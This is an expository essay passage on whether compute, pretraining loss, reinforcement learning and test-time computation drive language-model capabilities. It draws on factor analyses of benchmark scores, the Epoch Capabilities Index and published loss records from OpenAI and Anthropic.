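Compute might raise each ability separately, or it might raise one basic ability that the others depend on. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, looked for such dependencies in a public leaderboard with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Most of these models were made by fine-tuning, which means training a released base model further. The base model influences every score, so scores can correlate even if no ability affects another. Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the models fine-tuned from each base model separately.

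Their preliminary results count against a single shared space of abilities. Three components explained about 95% of the variance across the whole leaderboard, much as Ruan and colleagues had found. But when they repeated the analysis for the descendants of each of eight popular base models, the components were nearly the same for only five. The components for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B were clearly different.

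For the five that agreed, Jin and colleagues split the variation in scores into independent sources and searched for an order in which each ability depends only on earlier ones. One order fitted four of the base models well, with general problem-solving first, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. Instruction following could plausibly help with mathematics, because a test may mark a correct solution wrong if the answer is in the wrong format.

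In an experiment, training base models directly to follow instructions raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on instruction following from 33% to 50% and its score on hard competition mathematics from 23% to 28%. Qwen2.5 14B's mathematics score rose by three points. Llama 3 8B's instruction-following score rose from 12% to 50%, but its mathematics score stayed at 5%. The experiment therefore gives some support for a link between the two abilities in Qwen2.5, but none in Llama 3.

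Jin and colleagues compared scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general problem-solving, with pretraining compute across base models and models fine-tuned from them. An S-shaped curve accounted for 57% of the variation in scores, and fine-tuning made little difference. They conclude that compute predominantly determines general ability, which is a strong claim when 43% of the variation is unexplained. Their causal order of abilities can't add support for this claim, because all models fine-tuned from the same base model have the same pretraining compute. The order describes how abilities respond to fine-tuning, and they may respond differently to scaling up.

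### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. A formula based on pretraining compute leaves out both this extra training and the extra computation used when answering. *Prescriptive Scaling* is the best available check on whether pretraining compute still predicts benchmark scores. It combines results for about 5,000 leaderboard models with results for about 2,400 newly tested models released up to March 2026, including reasoning models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

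The study estimates the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed, rather than the average score. This approximates what a good developer can achieve and keeps poor fine-tuning from lowering the estimate. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 83% on instruction following, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on a harder version of MMLU, 54% on both the hardest competition mathematics and multistep reasoning about stories, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

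The ceilings for four of the six benchmarks were stable. When *Prescriptive Scaling* fitted a curve to one period and checked it on the next, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the target. New models up to March 2026 also mostly stayed under the old ceilings. Mathematics was the clear exception, as scores at high compute kept rising above the earlier curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on competition mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on the harder version of MMLU. Some of that gain comes from compute, since newer small models train on far more text than older ones did. But pretraining compute is no longer a good predictor of a model's mathematical ability, given the size of the increase and how much reinforcement learning has helped on this benchmark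 compared with the others.

The other four ceilings may have stayed stable partly because of how the leaderboard scores those tests. It uses the probability a model assigns to each answer option, so the model has no chance to reason first. The two tests whose ceilings moved, mathematics and instruction following, have the model write out its answer. The other four ceilings might therefore not be stable when reasoning models are tested the way people use them.

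The analysis also casts doubt on how many abilities improve with compute. Three components again explained about 95% of the variance, but only the leading one clearly rose with pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that all three generally rose with compute within families of base models. Both results can be right, because the newer analysis mixes families and includes the effects of training after pretraining, which may have changed mathematics and instruction following more than compute did. On this evidence, compute still raises average performance across a broad range of abilities, while a model's relative strengths, such as unusual skill at mathematics, come largely from other choices.

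Few developers of the strongest closed models disclose training compute, so there is little evidence of how well it predicts those models' scores. *Prescriptive Scaling* fitted curves to graduate-level science scores for those with known compute, using tests by the research group Epoch AI. An S-shaped curve did about as well as a more flexible one, which is better evidence for the shape of the relation than for its accuracy. Even a predictable gain in scores may not be worth its price. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

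## Whether a common factor in benchmark scores is a cause that can be changed

Ruan and colleagues reduced eight benchmarks to three combined scores, and the one that captured the most variation was close to an average of all eight. Other researchers, using methods that psychologists apply to human test scores, often find one factor that accounts for most of the differences between models. If that factor is a real property of the models, it may be what scale increases, but it may also be only a summary of scores that rise together for several reasons. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) draws the same distinction for people, between psychometric *g*, a pattern in test scores, and psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the pattern.

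### Factor analyses of models

Factor analysis treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used, has no separate error term, so variation specific to one test can affect the components.

Both methods start from the correlations between tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component takes a share of the variance equal to

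(1 + (K − 1)·r)/K.

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance. A high percentage means that the tests correlate strongly, whatever the reason. In people, this percentage is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an early analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023), *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. It covered 29 models on the tasks in HELM, a broad collection of language benchmarks, and found three factors, which Burnell and colleagues called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variance that the tasks shared and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The three-factor model fit the data poorly by the usual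 standards of social science, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to group 12 tests by abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no version of this grouping fitted the data acceptably. The data did fit a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The number of parameters explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor, which Ilić and Gignac preferred to call achievement rather than intelligence.

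More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' combined scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, had a correlation of only 0.09 with those averages. Ten models are too few for precise figures, but the contrast suggests that a strong factor in the usual benchmarks may not extend to every ability.

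*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, which appears to contradict the finding of a single common factor. The results differ partly because Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to account for 85% of the variance and required them to be uncorrelated. Rotating a set of factors leaves the fit unchanged, so the same scores can support either one broad factor with several small ones or several narrower factors of similar size.

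Leaving out 30% of the models at random hardly changed the eight factors, but their meaning is less clear. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names for the factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings, and the MMLU exam questions loaded most strongly on a factor named for fine-grained entailment and token bias. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores also correlated less strongly with human preference ratings (0.73) than a plain average of the task scores did (about 0.86). Maimon and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a few tasks closely aligned with those preferences.

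### How one factor can arise without one cause

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why test scores share a common factor, and Krakauer lists several of their explanations. The oldest, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, is that different tests require some of the same skills. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of five such tests will explain about 68% of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though no skill affects any other and there is no general ability. This explanation fits well with the theory that a language model learns a long list of separate facts and skills.

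Abilities may also help one another grow. A model that reads better can learn more mathematics from its training text, and a model that knows more mathematics can make sense of more physics. The scores would then correlate even if no single cause had raised them all. Jin and colleagues found that training one Qwen model to follow instructions also raised its mathematics score, which may be an example of one ability helping another. If abilities do help one another, training one would improve others, but how much would depend on which one a developer chose to train.

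Finally, some third variable may raise all the scores, and model size is an obvious candidate. The invented scores below show how size could produce a common factor from two unrelated abilities. Each cell gives a model's arithmetic score, followed by its translation score.

| Parameters | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40, 40 | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 20, 20 |
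| 10 billion | 60, 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| 100 billion | 80, 80 | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | 60, 60 |

Across all 12 models, arithmetic and translation have a correlation of 0.73, and one component explains 86% of the variance. Among models of the same size, the correlation is exactly zero, because a model that is good at arithmetic for its size is equally likely to be good or bad at translation. Each ability then accounts for half of the variance, and there is no general factor.

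We can't tell from the scores whether size caused the differences between the rows. If it did, scale would be a lever, since making a model ten times as large would add 20 points to both scores, and the common factor would be a result of that effect. But every correlation would be the same if the rows were labelled 2022, 2023 and 2024 instead, even though changing a model's release date wouldn't improve it.

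An analyst who had only the 10-billion-parameter models would find no common factor, even though size strongly affects both abilities, because those models are all the same size. Similarly, the pigeons' wings can't explain why one flies better than another. Nearly all developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and this shared text may help determine which abilities rise together, but the text can make one model score higher than another only where it differs between them.

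### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the steady improvement of models over time. The full dataset covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). One component accounted for 90% of the variance.

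Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance. Models that were unusually good at one thing for their date tended to be good at the others too, so the general factor isn't just a result of later models being better. But subtracting the trend also removes part of the effect of growing compute and better training methods, and we can't tell how much of the drop from 90% to 77% is due to either.

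The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variance that the first component explained on the five benchmarks. It explained 92% among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising their models through mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network handles each token), long chains of reasoning, external tools and extra training on code.

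This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Krakauer didn't vary any of these causes, and places the first reasoning models in the following period, so reasoning models can't explain this drop. The drop could also have occurred because many models scored close to the maximum on a test, or because the models in the sample were closer to one another in scale, since both weaken correlations. After September 2024 the first component's share fell further, to 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but only four models had complete results, too few for a statistical test. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90% on those four benchmarks.

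Krakauer also argues that the general factor masks specialisation. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, found that the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But the subtraction alone produces almost the same average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts across benchmarks, their average correlation has to be about −1/4.

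After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53. The harder reasoning tests therefore seem to vary partly independently of the more routine ones. But permutation tests, which shuffle the scores to see how large a factor chance would produce, supported only one factor in every sample large enough to test.

### Removing the effect of size

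Kearns had far more data, with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task that predicted its score from the logarithm of the number of parameters, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the eigenvalue of the leading common pattern, a measure of its strength, fell by a fifth.

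Fixing size removed the factor completely in the invented example but only partly in the real data, so something else also makes models better or worse across these tasks. One possible cause is the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between two models with the same number of parameters. Kearns therefore controlled for one part of scale, the number of parameters, but not for training compute. Other possible causes are the quality of the text, later training, and the descent of many leaderboard models from the same few base models.

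Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", which represents size and ability separately:

- ability = w·log N + the part that size doesn't explain
- adjusted score = the sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the task

N is the number of parameters, and each ability has its own weight w. For a score s on a task where guessing gives a score of c, the adjusted score is based on ln((s − c)/(1 − s)). This adjustment enlarges differences near chance and near a perfect score, where an S-shaped curve is flat.

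An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while the structured model produced three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, a stand-in for size. But when Kearns analysed the adjusted scores without including size, the three shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the adjustment to the scores, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but the version without it fit better overall.

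All three factors still rose with the number of parameters. The largest factor covers tasks such as counting objects and working out dates, and begins to rise in fairly small models. The next covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging what caused an event, and rises later. The smallest covers keeping track of changes over many steps and is mostly present in the largest models. If size is the cause, one would expect this pattern from a single lever that affects different abilities at different model sizes.

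The main advantage of separating size, ability and error should be better predictions. To test this, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the bottom 80% of models on the hidden task to learn how scores depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
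| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, on the timing of events. The much larger error from parameter count alone is more informative, because it shows that a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about its abilities that its size does not.

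Kearns acknowledges that the structured model can't establish causes. Its equations place size before ability, but that order is an assumption.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general factor becomes more useful if it can compare models that have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

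score = σ(α·(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used. The procedure estimates all the values of C, D and α together, looking for those that best match the known scores. A model needs results on only some of the benchmarks, provided there is enough overlap with other models.

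On a benchmark with α = 1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty would score 50%. A model one unit less capable would score 27%, and a model two units more capable would score 88%.

The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error for either, which suggests that these two models fix the scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

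Critics object that these units depend on the choice of curve as well as on the models. The equation can be rewritten with K = e^C and H = e^D:

score = K^α/(K^α + H^α).

This version predicts the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But whether progress is linear or exponential depends on which scale we call capability. If a model gains one unit of C each year, its capability rises linearly on the C scale, while on the K scale it is multiplied by about 2.7 each year.

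The finding that progress accelerated is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores can be used for little more than ranking the models. The mix of tests has also changed. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers train reasoning models for. Adding such tests can shift the meaning of "general capability" towards the strengths of the newest models.

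This matters little for whether scale is a lever, since a lever only has to raise abilities. It matters more for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because the ECI can rank models but can't measure whether two gains are equal or proportionate.

### What an experimenter can change

Experimenters can increase a language model's size and training data while keeping almost everything else the same, which psychologists can't do with a suspected cause of *g* in people, such as the efficiency of the brain's neurons. The results of these experiments are much better evidence for a common cause than any factor analysis, and they would still hold if the general factor in published scores became weaker.

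The general factor, on the other hand, doesn't reveal which cause raised a model's score. Three of Meta's models in Epoch AI's data illustrate the problem:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 |

Both Llama 2 models had the same amount of training text, so most of the 15-point difference between them probably comes from the tenfold difference in size. Llama 3 8B is almost as small as Llama 2 7B but scores 18 points higher, after training on much more text with a newer recipe. The two gains are similar, though the intervals are wide, and they have different causes. To find out how much of Llama 3's gain came from the extra text, someone would have to train Llama 3 8B with the new recipe on only as much text as Llama 2 had.

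## Models with similar pretraining loss and different ability

Nobody outside the laboratories can run a controlled comparison of the largest models, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of many of their models going back several years. In both records, loss hardly changed for long periods while the models kept improving. These periods are natural experiments, because one possible cause of the improvement, pretraining loss, stayed nearly constant without an experimenter holding it fixed.

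Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes got the same scores whenever they had the same loss, but those models had only been pretrained. The laboratories' records show how far this rule holds once developers add large amounts of reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's case for loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI, though they look separate, harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process. That process is training a program to compress a very large body of data.

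Compressing text and predicting it are equivalent tasks. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to store that token, so a better predictor can compress the same text into fewer bits. Log-perplexity, the measure Pachocki uses, is another name for pretraining loss.

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of unseen code from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If all the models split the code into the same tokens, that model could compress it to about 77% of the size GPT-3.5 would need. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster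 since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is useful for this because it summarizes broad ability in one number, it saturates more slowly than benchmark scores, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also be an early sign of abilities that no test covers yet, although it can't identify them. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

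OpenAI's curve also has a long flat stretch. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar losses. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. However, a change of tokenizer may make the curve look flatter than it should. The newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so the average loss per token would hide some improvement unless it were corrected for this change.

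### Equal loss, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study at OpenAI, replied for the company on 4 December with its own record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, partly because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

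The figures below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's models, on OpenAI's code** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
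| **Anthropic's models, on Anthropic's data** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
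| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses in the two halves of the table are not comparable, because each company used its own data and units. The index scores are on one scale, but Anthropic computed them all, testing its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. That could favour Claude, though it can't explain differences between models from the same company. For older models, the index agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's public index, on which o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1.

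o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their pretraining losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much a lower loss raises the score, since neither model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and a score 10 points higher. At that rate, a 22-point gain would require a reduction in loss of about 0.06, or three quarters of the reduction from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. One pair of models can't establish a reliable rate, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning evidently produced a gain that would otherwise have required a large advance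 in pretraining.

The three Claude Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rose by 10.5 points over eight months. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

In 2026, loss and ability improved together again. From Fable 5 to the November internal model, the loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.025 and their score rose by 16.4 points. The August internal model was an exception, with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. That seems right. Better pretraining still helps, but models with equal loss can have very different abilities.

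We can't tell from these comparisons which other cause was responsible. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI changed both the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the reasoning, and it probably changed the training data for the later stages too. In Woodward's terms, the intervention on reinforcement learning did not hold the other causes fixed.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training or by measuring the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Neither has to weaken the finished model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

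### A regression on open models

Outsiders can measure the loss of any model whose parameters are public. Ivanov did this for the base models of 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted the equation

ECI = a + b·L + c·t,

where L is the base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant c measures how fast ability rises over time among models with equal loss.

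The fit was close (R² = 0.90), and c, the rate of improvement at fixed loss, was 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so improvement at fixed loss was about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%). If this result also held elsewhere, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

The 6.9 points include everything that improved with time and did not lower the loss. That could include better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better training examples written by stronger models, and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The figure excludes the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models were reasoning models. The ratio compares an average trend across the 19 models with the trend of only the best ones, so the other 48% is not a direct measurement of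 what lower loss contributed.

Ivanov's sample has only nineteen models and leaves out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the machine. Simple changes to the method had little effect on the estimate. Restricting the data to one laboratory changed it more, although 52% stayed within the margins of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit on loss gave developers a reason to put more effort into everything else.

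OpenAI's use of code to measure loss may be another weakness. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. The curve would then exaggerate the general improvement in prediction. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small.

Ivanov checked this with nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all from after the models' training data ended. Average losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and using one kind instead of another hardly changed the 52%. This is good evidence that code is acceptable test data for the open models, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve, since a company's own code could be unusual in ways that public code is not. Losses on individual datasets were also less consistent with one another than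 the averages were, which is a reason to distrust small differences measured on any single dataset.

### How reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it achieves, rather than for predicting what people wrote, as pretraining does. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each answer. Training then makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

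Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the procedure reinforces the right attempts with a weight of +0.75 and discourages the others with a weight of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one right answer in eight attempts only about 8% of the time, compared with 57% for a model with a 10% chance.

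Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because a model that has learned more from text succeeds more often on its early attempts and so has more successes to learn from. The laboratories' loss records don't include what a model learns through reinforcement learning, because the laboratories measure the base model's loss before that training begins.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more of the problems. This fits Pachocki's view that later methods harness what pretraining provides. But *ProRL*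 (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

For users, the difference may matter less than it seems. A base model that finds a proof once in 500 attempts is not much help unless someone can recognize the correct one. Training that raises the success rate to one in two has added an ability in any ordinary sense of the word.

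Controlled experiments suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning follow a predictable curve, though not the same one as pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics chips to compare training methods. They fitted scores on unseen problems to

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

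where R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness.

For example, if B = 1, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 45% at C_mid. It reaches 57% with ten times as much compute and 59.7% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds less than three points.

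Many details of the reinforcement-learning method affected only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and accurately predicted the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its earlier part. With a good recipe, developers can therefore set reinforcement-learning compute and forecast the result, which is the first requirement for a lever. However, the experiments mostly measured success on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about whether this compute affects a broad range of abilities.

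### More computation for each answer

A trained model can also use more computation to answer a question. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. It can also produce many separate answers and choose among them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to improving a person's intuition, and extra computation at answer time to giving the person longer to think.

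When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it plotted accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against each kind of compute, with a logarithmic horizontal axis in both cases. Forethought warns that people easily misread such charts, because what looks like steady improvement takes rapidly growing amounts of compute. If every tenfold increase adds ten points, a gain of thirty points takes a thousand times the compute.

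OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems in the 2024 competition, while o1 solved 74% with one answer to each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Switching to a reasoning model therefore improved the score much more than producing a thousand times as many answers afterwards. A model may not make good use of extra time without training.

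Extra answers help most when there is a way to identify the right one. A programmer can run tests on a thousand candidate programs and keep one that passes. But someone with a thousand drafts of a research proposal may not be able to tell which is best until the research has been done.

Extra computation at answer time can sometimes replace a larger model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two at equal total compute. With more computation per answer, a small model could beat one 14 times as large on problems that the small model could already solve some of the time. Extra computation did not work well as a replacement on the hardest problems, which the small model rarely solved.

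Training also uses its compute once, before the model is released, while reasoning uses compute for every answer. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, not counting the extra operations needed to handle very long texts. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, as many as 42 million such answers. Long reasoning can therefore improve a few thousand important answers with little compute compared with training, but improving a service with a billion users this way takes a great deal.

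### The faster trend since 2024

The top scores on Epoch AI's public index rose faster once reasoning models arrived. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about three months earlier, scored 130. At the slower pace of non-reasoning models, three months would have added only 1.5 points. In December, o1 scored six points higher than o1-mini, and the best scores continued to rise at the faster pace after that.

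OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat through most of 2024 and 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, so lower loss can't explain why its reasoning models improved faster in those years.

The exact timing is less certain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the index around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI notes that both roughly coincide with reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. With so few leading models, a gap of a few months is only weak evidence against a link, but the rough match in timing is not strong evidence that these changes caused the accelerations.

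Comparing companies provides a better test. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts, that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's trend steepened only once, to about twice its earlier slope. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, each should follow that company's adoption of it.

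Many people have attributed Anthropic's later acceleration to AI coding agents helping with its research. Nostalgebraist suggests the explanation may be simpler, since OpenAI accelerated similarly before coding agents were much use. Anthropic's base models also improved substantially while its trend was changing, which complicates both explanations. Their loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed to the acceleration.

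### Several levers or one budget

These results can be read in two ways. In the first, developers have at least three levers: pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation at answer time. They can change each one without changing the others, and the effects differ. In the second, the lever is total computation, and these are three ways to use it.

Treating compute as a single budget has some merit. Chinchilla's designers already had to divide training compute between parameters and data, and dividing it among more uses is the same kind of decision. Snell and colleagues found that one use can partly replace another. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it.

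But no one has published a rule comparable to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter for dividing total compute among all three uses. The best division depends on the task, how often people will use the model, and how good the base model already is. Even the totals are mostly secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not say how much went into each stage.

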